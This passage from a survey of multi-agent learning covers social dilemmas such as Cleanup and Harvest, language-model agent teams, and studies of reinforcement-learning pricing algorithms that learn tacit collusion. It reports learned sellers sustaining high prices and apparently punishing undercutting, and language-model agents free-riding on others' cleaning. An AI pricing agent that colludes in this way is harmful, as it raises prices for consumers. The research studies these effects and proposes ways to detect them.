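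Credit-assignment methods do not always help in Cleanup. Sunehag and colleagues train a network that splits the team's value into a sum of one value per agent. Guo and colleagues found that this method beat selfish learning in all three versions of Harvest, but they do not list Cleanup among its successes. They attribute the method's limits to the sum, which cannot represent complex interactions between agents. Cleanup depends heavily on such interactions, because cleaning is useful only if someone picks the apples, which grow only if someone cleans.

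### Agents that can explain the dilemma

A language model can work out that a dirty river stops apples from growing, without learning it from thousands of episodes. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in new versions of both games, with teams of five copies of the same model. In OpenCleanup, agents have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, the value of an apple and how fast it grows back depend on its colour and ripeness. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The models' weights did not change, but agents wrote notes and carried them from one trial to the next. Agents saw only their own scores and could not communicate.

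The effective number of cleaners measures how widely a team shared the cleaning. It is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does everything. It fell over the trials for seven of the eight models. The exception was the small model Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents seem to have shared the cleaning more widely only because they took longer to master the tools. After a successful trial, one agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Agents also tended to credit their high scores to their own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that had made it possible. These agents thus faced both an incentive to free-ride and a credit-assignment problem.

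In OpenHarvest, every team ran out of apples in every trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last longest, because the agents understood that they should wait for regrowth. They did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile, because the others would strip the patches anyway. Understanding regrowth did not give them a way to stop the others from eating.

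The researchers then put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even after it detected that another agent never cleaned. This mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the Claude Opus 5.5 team, but Claude's own return was far lower than in that team. The exact differences between models are uncertain because each game had only three maps.

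In OpenHarvest, the same model could not protect the apples when it was the only one holding back. It soon wrote that leaving them to regrow was "futile" and stopped doing so. The apples ran out about as quickly as they did in the other models' own teams.

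## When independent learners cooperate or collude without being designed to

Groups of selfish learners did badly in Cleanup and Harvest, but pairs of them often do well in simulated markets. For two competing sellers, charging a high price is a form of cooperation, because both earn more if both do it but each gains by undercutting the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that separate Q-learners learned to charge high prices without communicating or being told to collude. This is the main evidence against the claim that independent learners always learn to defect.

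### A market with two sellers

Each seller has one product, which costs 1 to make. Customers buy from seller 1, buy from seller 2 or buy nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1's sales are

exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and its profit is p₁ − 1 for each sale. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 1.473, the competitive price. Their combined profit is highest if both charge 1.925, the monopoly price. The table gives each seller's profit at these two prices.

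| | Other charges 1.925 | Other charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.925** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.473** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The best single-round reply to a rival charging 1.925 is a price of about 1.66, which earns 0.41. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price if the discount factor γ is above about 0.4.

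In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, two sellers chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and saw both prices from the previous round. Each seller had its own Q-table with 3,375 entries and a discount factor γ of 0.95. The sellers first chose prices at random, then explored less over time. A run ended when neither seller's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds.

The researchers measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. The gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. In the combination they studied most closely, it averaged 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

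Two controls suggest that retaliation matters. When γ was only 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Without memory of past prices, sellers gained only slightly more than the coarse price list alone would produce. The first control is confounded, because a lower γ also gives new rewards more weight in each update, as Calvano and colleagues point out.

### Forcing one seller to undercut

High prices could also mean that the sellers had never discovered that undercutting pays. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in each trained pair to make the most profitable single-round price cut, then let it return to its learned policy in the next round. The other seller followed its own learned policy throughout.

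The other seller responded by cutting its price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. After a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before recovering, which they would not expect if prices simply returned to their usual level. But prices could also dip in this way if the learned policies responded to every unfamiliar pair of prices by moving to low prices first. Their own maps of the policies show roughly this pattern, even after both sellers had deviated.

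### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence from German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The figures below are from the paper's 2021 working version.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

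Stations that do well may also be likelier to adopt, which would distort a simple comparison. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether an individual station would. They estimated the following effects on profit margins:

| Market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | About 9% higher |
| Station with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
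| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | About 38% higher |

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins began to rise about a year after both competing stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the algorithms learning slowly. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

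These results are good evidence that the software weakened competition, but they do not show how. The researchers could not inspect the programs, so they don't know whether they were independent reinforcement learners. A program hard-coded to follow every price cut within minutes would also make undercutting less attractive. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand such software and test it in a simulated market.

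### Does the response deter undercutting?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulated pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners, then froze the trained policies and tested them further. The trained pairs averaged 0.67 on a price index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force a seller to undercut for one round | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
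| Force a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level | The other seller cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
| Match sellers from different training runs | Price index falls to 0.13 |
| Replace the partner with a grim-trigger seller | 77% of sellers undercut it within four rounds |
| Find the best possible policy against the trained partner | Profit rises by 17.5% on average |

In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from all 225 possible situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that these pairs would return to high prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence of punishment.

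This argument is too strong by itself, because two win-stay lose-shift players in the donation game also return to mutual cooperation from every situation within two rounds, yet their strategy deters defection whenever γ is above 1/2. The comparison is relevant to pricing because *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) finds that the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market learn win-stay lose-shift. The response to price rises is not conclusive either. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues find it puzzling in a later note, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), but point out that grim trigger also punishes price rises.

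In the rematching test, each seller's policy worked only with the partner it had trained with. Even sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price did badly together, apparently because they had learned different ways of returning to that price. But policies that fail with new partners could still deter undercutting in the original pair.

The last test in the table is stronger evidence against the punishment account. In the forced-deviation test, the seller returns to its learned policy after one round, and that policy may handle the price war badly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best price in every situation against the partner's fixed policy. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Under the learned policies, a brief price cut therefore reduced a seller's profit, but a longer deviation was usually profitable.

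This appears to conflict with the original study, in which about half of the runs ended in a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier check covered only cases where a seller changed its price once and then followed its learned policy. Most of their pairs also trained for a fixed two million steps, whereas the original study trained pairs until their policies were stable. When they trained five more pairs until stable, the best policy still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell how often such sellers reach an exact equilibrium.

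### High prices from outdated estimates

Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, argues that the sellers don't learn to undercut, even if it pays, because they experiment at the same time. Each seller forms its first estimates while its rival is also pricing at random, and these estimates persist after both have nearly stopped exploring.

The market above shows how this can happen, even to sellers with no memory of past prices. Against a rival that prices at random, a seller's best price is about 1.58, which earns 0.31 on average. Once both sellers stop experimenting and charge 1.58, each earns only 0.27. Their estimates for that price fall, so they switch to other prices. If both then happen to charge 1.82, each earns 0.33 and no other price has an estimate above 0.31, so neither seller changes. Either seller could earn 0.37 by cutting its price to 1.62, but its estimate for that price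 still dates from when its rival priced at random.

This is a pricing version of the false cooperation that too little exploration can produce in a one-round donation game. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai find a related effect among sellers that run price experiments and ignore their rivals. Prices can reach the monopoly level when the experiments have little noise, but stay competitive when the experiments are noisy. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning firms can get locked into high prices with or without punishment. It also reports earlier work in which sellers priced competitively once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned.

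In a 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues accept that such "spurious" collusion exists but attribute it mainly to optimistic starting values. If every initial estimate is far too high, a seller tries each price until its estimate falls to a realistic level, and may stop exploring too soon. They compared this form of exploration with random exploration in a market where both products are identical, each unit costs 1 to produce, and customers will pay up to 2.

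| Sellers | Optimistic starting values | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Well above cost | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost |
| One-round memory, γ near 0 | Well above cost | Near cost |
| One-round memory, high γ | Well above cost | High, with more than 80% of monopoly profits |

With random exploration, prices were high only when sellers had enough memory to retaliate and valued future profits enough for retaliation to matter. This supports a role for learned responses, but the question remains open because Lambin reports that prices also exceed the competitive level in a memoryless version of the original market, where Calvano and colleagues had found only small gains.

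The studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. Outdated estimates alone do not easily explain why memory and patience raise prices considerably under random exploration. But most of the trained pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined left profits untaken, so their high prices also depended on incomplete learning.

### Would real firms learn this way?

Even at moderate settings, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. At one price change every five minutes, this would take about eight years, although prices began to rise much earlier. Firms could train their software in a simulation first, but coordination is specific to the partner. When Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers and let them continue learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original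 training time.

*Artificial Collusion* objects that the sellers in such studies also share an algorithm, settings, a list of prices and a starting date. The paper argues that this much synchronisation is so unlikely without an agreement that it suggests an explicit cartel. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) adds that exploration during training costs the sellers nothing, so it works like a rehearsal before the real game.

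Firms that choose their algorithms separately might still end up with high prices. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, each player picks the exploration rate of its own Q-learner, and in every equilibrium of this choice both players earn more than in the one-round equilibrium. This result assumes that firms choose within one family of algorithms. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov simulated a wider choice and found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit sellers whose high prices come from poor learning. A firm whose algorithm is exploited in this way would have a reason to replace it.

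### Deep networks as sellers

Deep learning methods can also collude, but their results vary more. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Q-tables with three deep methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic, which learns a policy together with value estimates. The Q-tables produced collusion in all three markets tested. The deep methods always colluded in the market where sellers have limited capacity, but sometimes priced competitively in the market with the type of demand used by Calvano and colleagues. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's experience, tended to collude less than methods that reuse old experience. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also reports prices above the competitive level for PPO and DQN.

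*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2023) trained pairs of deep Q-networks with the same costs and demand as the original study. Over 100 runs, the networks charged 1.646 on average, 38% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Unlike the Q-table sellers, they followed price rises. When one seller's price rose by 0.157 for five rounds, the other raised its own by about 0.10. After a fall of the same size, the other lowered its price by about 0.06.

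This looks more like ordinary collusion, but Banerjee's design contributes to it. Each network received a summary of its rival's recent price movements and chose among six moves relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or cutting below it. A seller that always matched its rival's price would follow every rise and fall without having learned to respond to them differently.

A second experiment gives better evidence of deterrence. Banerjee forced one seller to make a large price cut and found that the rival's response made it unprofitable. The same cut became profitable when a group of buyers had committed to buying from that seller for a while, which partly protected it from retaliation. Sellers trained in markets with such buyers charged about 6% more than the competitive price, compared with 12% without them.

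### Cooperation from varied partners

In these markets, each learner usually trains with one partner. Weis and colleagues instead trained learners with a mix of partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs (b = 2, c = 1). Each learner had a recurrent network that could remember all 100 rounds of a game. It played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn uniformly at random. The learner was not told which kind of partner it had.

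The experiments tested two learning methods. A2C is an ordinary policy-gradient method with a learned estimate of future reward. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the course of a game, including the agent's own actions. At each move, a PPI agent simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action that leads to higher reward.

With both methods, learners came to cooperate with each other on average across 10 random seeds. Two controls led to mutual defection. In one, learners played only each other. In the other, they still played varied partners but knew from the start of each game whether their partner was another learner or a fixed strategy, and which fixed strategy. An agent with this information does not need to work out its partner's behaviour during the game. It can learn to always defect against other learners while replying well to each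 fixed strategy.

Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation in stages:

1. **Adapting within a game.** A learner that trained only against fixed random strategies learned to identify its partner's strategy and play a best response to it, all within one game.
2. **Exploiting that adaptation.** The researchers froze this learner and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion and earned about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.
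3. **Meeting another extortionist.** Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and their updates reinforced the change.

The reciprocity threshold c/b, which is 1/2 in this game, helps explain the second and third stages. Suppose an extortionist cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after it defects. Its degree of reciprocity is 0.6, which is above the threshold, so an adaptive partner does best by always cooperating. The partner then earns 0.2 per round, while the extortionist earns 1.4. When two such extortionists meet, each can gain by cooperating more, because the other's reciprocity is above the threshold. The first updates therefore make both more forgiving.

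This resembles the opponent-shaping route to cooperation described earlier, but here an extortionist exploits how its partner adapts within a game instead of how the partner's network changes. The learners need no special term to account for their effect on a partner's learning.

The evidence is strongest for PPI. In the third stage, A2C pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection. A2C reached cooperation when it trained with the full mix of partners, so the fixed strategies may also help keep cooperation stable. However, the two experiments used different learning settings, which could explain the difference. For PPI, the control without fixed strategies changed two things at once, because the researchers also replaced the initial training data with random play.

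These agents were independent learners in the usual sense, but the researchers deliberately gave them a mix of partners that made reciprocity useful. Pairs of identical language models, such as those in Piche and colleagues' experiments, can also adapt within a game, but they trained without such a mix and learned to defect.

### Conditions for unplanned cooperation

The table compares the main cases, including the shared Q-table and the large population that McAvoy and colleagues re-paired at random, both described earlier.

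| Case | Memory | Patience | Partners | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing with random exploration | One round | High | One to three, always the same | Estimates based on a random rival |
| Pricing with optimistic estimates | Not needed | Not needed | One, always the same | Estimates far too high |
| *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* | One round | Moderate to high | A copy of the learner | Moderately optimistic estimates |
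| Weis and colleagues | Whole game | High | Half learners, half fixed random strategies | New networks (A2C) or networks trained on random strategies (PPI) |
| McAvoy and colleagues | One round | High, in very long games | Changing, from a population of 1,000 | Varied strategies, some close to tit-for-tat |

All these cases involve small groups. Most of the games have two players, and the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' market fell as the number of sellers rose to four. Learners need memory and patience to reciprocate in these games, but not to reach high prices, as the sellers with optimistic estimates show. Memory and patience are also not enough to ensure reciprocity, since Foerster and colleagues' naive learners had both and still defected.

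Varied partners are not essential, but they can compensate when learners start with little reciprocity. Optimistic estimates also help, because Q-learners abandon defection when its rewards fall short of those estimates. These cases lack most of the difficulties of Cleanup and Harvest. Cooperation takes a single action, each player usually sees what the other did, and no learner has to discover a long sequence of unrewarded actions.

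### Separating reciprocity from accident

A researcher who finds unexpected cooperation can start by turning off learning and exploration in both agents, then forcing one agent to defect in some trials and cooperate in others. Both sets of trials should start from the same situations, so that only the forced choice differs. Comparing them shows whether the partner's later behaviour depends on that choice.

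A return to cooperation should be compared with a baseline, because even random policies can produce such a return. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled Q-tables with random numbers, prices returned to their earlier level after 70% of forced changes, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Prices also returned almost three times as fast with trained pairs.

The next step is to find the best response to the frozen partner, including plans with several defections. In the running example with γ = 0.9, always defecting against a win-stay lose-shift partner returns 15.8, compared with 20 for cooperating. A single defection also returns less than cooperating, so cooperation is the best response. Against a partner that always cooperates, always defecting returns 30, so an agent that still cooperates with this partner has missed a profitable deviation.

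If the policies are stored in small tables, a computer can find the best response exactly. With deep networks, the researcher has to train new agents against the frozen partner, starting some from the cooperative agent's policy and others from defection. If any of them gets clearly more reward by defecting, the original cooperation was not an equilibrium. If none does, that is weaker evidence that it was one, because the new agents may have failed to find a better policy.

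Finally, the researcher can pair the agents with partners from other runs. If they still cooperate, their strategy works beyond the original pair. If cooperation breaks down but the best-response test found no profitable deviation, the agents are reciprocating in a way that works only with their original partner.

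## Is defection a learning failure or the right choice for each agent?

In the repeated donation game with γ = 0.9, two agents that always defect each get a total of 0, while two win-stay lose-shift players who start by cooperating get 20 each. Neither player in either pair can gain by changing its policy alone. Whether the defectors have made a mistake depends on the standard we use, and researchers use at least three.

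### The case that defection is correct

An agent whose partner always defects loses 1 every time it cooperates. Training on its own reward should teach it to stop cooperating, and a better optimiser would teach it sooner. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out that policy-gradient methods still optimise each agent's own return, even with refinements such as baselines, entropy bonuses and centralised critics. On this view, a low group return results from the game's incentives rather than a failure to learn.

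Garrido-Merchán makes the strongest version of the argument. A central planner controlling every agent can often get a higher total reward than independent learners. He argues that this gap is expected in equilibrium, and that closing it requires changing the rewards, not improving the optimiser. In one of his examples, adding a free link to a network raises the equilibrium cost by a third, although the lowest possible cost stays the same. Each user is already choosing its own best route, so better learning would not help.

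This argument is convincing when the planner's solution is not an equilibrium, as in the one-round donation game. But in a repeated game, by the folk theorem, patient agents can sustain cooperation out of self-interest, so part of the gap between the planner's reward and the learners' may be reward that selfish agents could have earned.

### The case that defection is a failure

The view that defection is a learning failure can also be argued from each agent's own reward alone. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. At their discount factor, mutual grim trigger was also an equilibrium and would have given each agent −1 per round, a better result for both.

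Lerer and Peysakhovich add that people do discover cooperative strategies in repeated games with parameters similar to those where their own learners failed. A different learning rule can also improve results without any change to the rewards. In CleanUp-lite, Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents in mixed groups fired at each other less, which left more time for harvesting.

It is harder to say which agent failed. If one of two defectors switches to win-stay lose-shift, it cooperates every second round and loses a discounted total of about 5.3 at γ = 0.9. The pair has missed a better equilibrium, but neither agent could have reached it alone.

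A partner that is still learning may change its strategy. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) illustrate this in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* with the following game, where the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Whatever the column player does, Down gives the row player 1 more than Up. But if the row player keeps playing Down, the column player learns to play Left, and the row player gets 2 per round. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player learns to play Right, and the row player gets 3. Compared with always playing Down, the row player therefore gets 1 less per round while the column player is learning and 1 more per round afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, always playing Up gives the higher discounted return if the column player switches within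 68 rounds. At γ = 0.9, the column player must switch within six.

The same applies in the donation game. A committed tit-for-tat player gives an independent learner a reason to cooperate, because its degree of reciprocity is 1, above the threshold of 1/3. An agent that settles for mutual defection with such a learner may be giving up reward it could have secured on its own by committing to tit-for-tat.

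### What the learning rule is for

Shoham and colleagues argue that research on multi-agent learning mixes five aims, each with its own measure of success. The right-hand column below applies each aim to mutual defection in the repeated donation game.

| Aim | What mutual defection would mean |
|---|---|
| Compute an equilibrium | Success, because the learners found one |
| Describe how people or animals learn | A poor model wherever the real subjects cooperate |
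| Find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other | Failure if a player would gain by switching to another rule |
| Control a team with a common reward | Failure, because only the team's total matters |
| Earn one agent a high reward against a given class of opponents | Failure if those opponents would have learned to cooperate |

On this third view, a learning rule describes how an agent behaves and does not define what is rational, so convergence to defection is a property of Q-learning and doesn't show that defection is rational. In some games, naive learning also fails by the third aim. Meulemans and colleagues' agent escaped mutual defection by extorting a naive learner, so a player facing a naive learner can gain by using a different rule.

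Formal standards of learning can be misleading too. A no-regret learner compares its reward with what a single fixed action would have earned against the same sequence of opponent moves. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds and earn 200 each. Always defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 300, so each player has a regret of 100. But a tit-for-tat partner would have retaliated, leaving the defector with a total of 3. Shoham and colleagues object that the no-regret criterion therefore requires constant defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

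Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, replied that the field is broader than this game-theoretic framing. Garrido-Merchán considers the original critique still unanswered and advises researchers to name their target before they evaluate a method. That advice resolves only part of the dispute. Agents trained to maximise their own reward have a stated target, and a researcher can check whether they missed it.

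### Three tests

The first check is whether the agents' policies can reciprocate. Policies without memory, for example, cannot, so they always defect in any equilibrium of the repeated donation game. If no policy the network can represent sustains cooperation, more training will not produce it.

Next, the researcher freezes every agent but one and retrains that one on its own reward. Garrido-Merchán recommends adding up how much each agent can gain this way, a total known as NashConv. At γ = 0.9, NashConv is 0 for two players who always defect and for two who play win-stay lose-shift. It is 20 for two players who always cooperate, because each could gain 10 by defecting, raising its return from 20 to 30.

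Researchers need a frozen partner that reciprocates to test whether a learner can cooperate when cooperation earns more reward. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained an agent in the coin game against a partner that always defected and another that always cooperated. The agent learned to defect against both, although its training method was meant to encourage cooperation. Neither partner responded to the agent's actions, so defection was the best reply to each.

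The retraining should start from several different policies, as in the previous section's tests, but here they should also include any that researchers trained with other rewards or on an easier version of the game.

NashConv does not distinguish good equilibria from bad ones, so the last test is to look for an equilibrium in which every agent earns more. One way is to train a cooperative group by any available method, then restore individual rewards and continue training. If the agents keep cooperating and none can gain by retraining alone, the selfish group missed an outcome its members would have preferred.

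| Can one agent gain by retraining alone? | Is there a better equilibrium for these policies? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | The agent failed to learn its best response |
| No | No | Defection is right for each agent, given the game and the network |
| No | Yes | Each agent learned its best response, but the group reached a worse equilibrium |

### Reading a Schelling diagram as a test

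A Schelling diagram applies a limited version of the frozen-partner test. Let C(x) and D(x) be the returns of a cooperator and a defector when x of the other agents cooperate. A group with k cooperators is in equilibrium, as far as these two policies go, if

C(k − 1) ≥ D(k − 1) and D(k) ≥ C(k)

Under the first condition, no cooperator gains by switching to the defecting policy, and under the second, no defector gains by switching to the cooperative one. The diagram compares only these two policies, so its result depends on how the researchers obtained them.

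*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes another quantity researchers can read from the diagram, the minimum viable coalition size. This is the smallest number of cooperators at which each earns more than it would if everyone defected. Such a coalition can still fall apart, because a member may earn even more by leaving.

### Cleanup: a coalition of three

Guo and colleagues report that in the SocialJax version of Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. Suppose, for illustration, that when enough agents clean, each cleaner also has time to eat one apple and everyone else eats four.

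| Other agents cleaning | Return from cleaning | Return from not cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 4 |

If nobody cleans, a lone cleaner gains nothing, so retraining one agent against six frozen free-riders would not help. But three cleaners and four free-riders also form an equilibrium, in which all seven agents earn more. Selfish agents could fail to reach it because three of them have to start cleaning at about the same time, and each would rather be one of the four free-riders.

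The better equilibrium exists only if the agents that clean also collect apples. Under shared rewards, an agent can clean full-time and still be rewarded for the apples that others collect. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from groups with common reward, so their diagram may understate the reward a selfish agent could get by both cleaning and collecting.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by Willis, Du and colleagues, provides evidence that selfish agents can both clean and harvest. In their version of the game, three of the seven agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and went back only when growth had stopped. The researchers gave these agents a head start by first training a lone agent with pollution capped at the level where growth stops, so that any cleaning produced some apples. They also needed only two simultaneous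 cleaners to reduce pollution, instead of three. Still, the result suggests that SocialJax's selfish groups got nothing largely because they never discovered how to start.

Diagrams from other versions support only part of this account. Hughes and colleagues created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small group reward. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that their diagram shows greed, meaning that a defector earns more than a cooperator when everyone else cooperates, and it found the same pattern among human players. In a later study, Guo and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna play both roles in OpenCleanup, with prompts that told it to care about the group or only about its own score. Greed appeared there too, but a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than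 an agent did when everyone defected, so universal defection was not an equilibrium in that version.

### Why two studies disagree about Harvest

In open Harvest, Guo and colleagues found that an agent does better to cooperate if all the others cooperate, but Willis and colleagues found that it does better to defect however many others cooperate. If the first result is right, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium that selfish learners fail to reach, whereas the second implies that each agent has a reason to abandon it.

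| Study | Defectors | Cooperators | Does defecting pay when all others cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, SocialJax | Trained on individual reward | Trained on common reward | No |
| Willis and colleagues | Trained on individual reward, starting from skilled single-agent policies | Same start, trained with partly shared rewards | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues, OpenHarvest | Language model told to maximise its own score | Same model told to care about the group | Yes |

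Guo and colleagues explain their result by noting that a single defector usually eats the last apple in a patch, so nothing grows back. Their common-reward groups collected about 420 apples, or 60 per agent, while their selfish groups collected 67 in total. If a lone defector destroyed the supply as quickly as a selfish group does, it would have to eat nearly all of a 67-apple harvest to get more than a cooperator's 60.

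Willis and colleagues' defectors also tended to eat the last apple, but they had started from policies that harvested well alone. On that map, a single agent collected more apples than a group of seven cooperators did in total (about 77 each), so six restrained partners leave plenty for a skilled harvester. Episode length cannot explain the disagreement, because their episodes lasted 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, which should make a defector lose more from depletion. Differences between the maps could explain some of it.

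The most likely explanation is that the two studies compare different kinds of defector. A best response to six cooperators earns at least as much as the cooperative policy, because the agent could adopt that policy. SocialJax's defectors earned less, so they were not playing a best response. They had learned among other selfish agents, who would soon take any apple they left. The diagram shows that stripping the patches is a bad response to six cooperators, but it doesn't show that restraint is the best one. An agent might earn more than a restrained one by taking more than its share while always leaving enough apples for regrowth.

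OpenHarvest fits this explanation, since a language model can adjust to restrained partners without having trained among selfish ones. Its apples grow by different rules, though, so the comparison is loose. Hughes and colleagues' method favours defectors by design, because they made Harvest cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. An unrestricted agent can do everything a restricted one can, so a defector that learns well should earn at least as much.

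Willis and colleagues' training runs also suggest that restraint is unstable in larger groups. In groups of five or more, agents that harvested more heavily earned more at first, and returns collapsed for everyone only after the others did the same. Neither study ran the decisive test, which is to freeze six cooperators and train the seventh on its own reward, starting from the cooperative policy. If the seventh agent kept harvesting with restraint, SocialJax's interpretation would be right.

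### What the self-interest level measures

The self-interest level from the section on group size measures how much reward sharing it takes to remove a dilemma. If each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward, agent i receives

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The level, s*, is the largest s at which cooperating is each agent's better choice whatever the others do. In one round of the donation game, cooperating changes an agent's reward after sharing by −s + 3(1 − s), which is positive if s is below 0.75. The higher the level, the less sharing is needed to make cooperating the better choice. The lowest possible level is 1/n, where every agent in effect receives the common reward.

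Willis and colleagues estimate the level in Markov games by training selfish agents, then lowering s in steps and continuing training at each step. The estimate is the largest s at which the group's return is not statistically worse than the best they observed. In Harvest, the estimate is 0.29 to 0.33 because the average return over five runs jumps from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. In Cleanup, it is between 0.25 and 0.29.

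At s = 0.29, an agent in a group of seven values another agent's apple about 0.4 times as much as its own. At s = 0.25, the ratio is 0.5, which is also where SocialJax's Cleanup groups did best. The Harvest results agree less well, since SocialJax's open Harvest groups were still far below their best return at a ratio of 0.5, perhaps because their agents had not been trained alone.

A low self-interest level does not prove that selfish agents have no cooperative equilibrium. Willis and colleagues start from selfish behaviour, so they measure how much reward sharing it takes to change that behaviour. When they started from single-agent policies instead, groups learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than the estimated level requires. In the donation game, the one-round level is 0.75, but patient players in the repeated game can sustain cooperation while keeping all of their own reward.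 The estimate also depends on how well the agents learn, so longer training or more runs could change it.

### Verdicts by game

The clearest learning failure is in Externality Mushrooms, where Willis and colleagues' Schelling diagram shows that agents generally earn more with the cooperative policy. Adding agents gradually raised the group's return there, but sharing rewards did not. In Harvest, sharing rewards restored the returns, while adding agents gradually did not prevent the collapse. Defection is a learning failure if better training fixes it under the same rewards, but incentives are the more likely cause if only new rewards fix it.

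| Case | Can one agent gain by retraining alone? | Better equilibrium under the same rewards? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, one round | No | No | Right choice |
| Repeated donation game, policies without memory | No | Not for these policies | Right choice, but the design rules out cooperation |
| Foerster and colleagues' naive learners | Almost nothing | Yes | The pair missed a better equilibrium |
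| Cleanup in SocialJax | No, if nobody else cleans | Probably, with three cleaners who also eat | Mainly a failure to discover joint cleaning |
| Open Harvest, seven agents | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably the right choice for each agent |
| Externality Mushrooms, five agents | Yes | Yes | Learning failure |

The conclusion about Harvest could change if agents learned to punish over-harvesting. The policies in these diagrams differ mainly in how much they harvest, so the diagrams do not show whether group retaliation against over-harvesters could make restraint the better choice for each agent.
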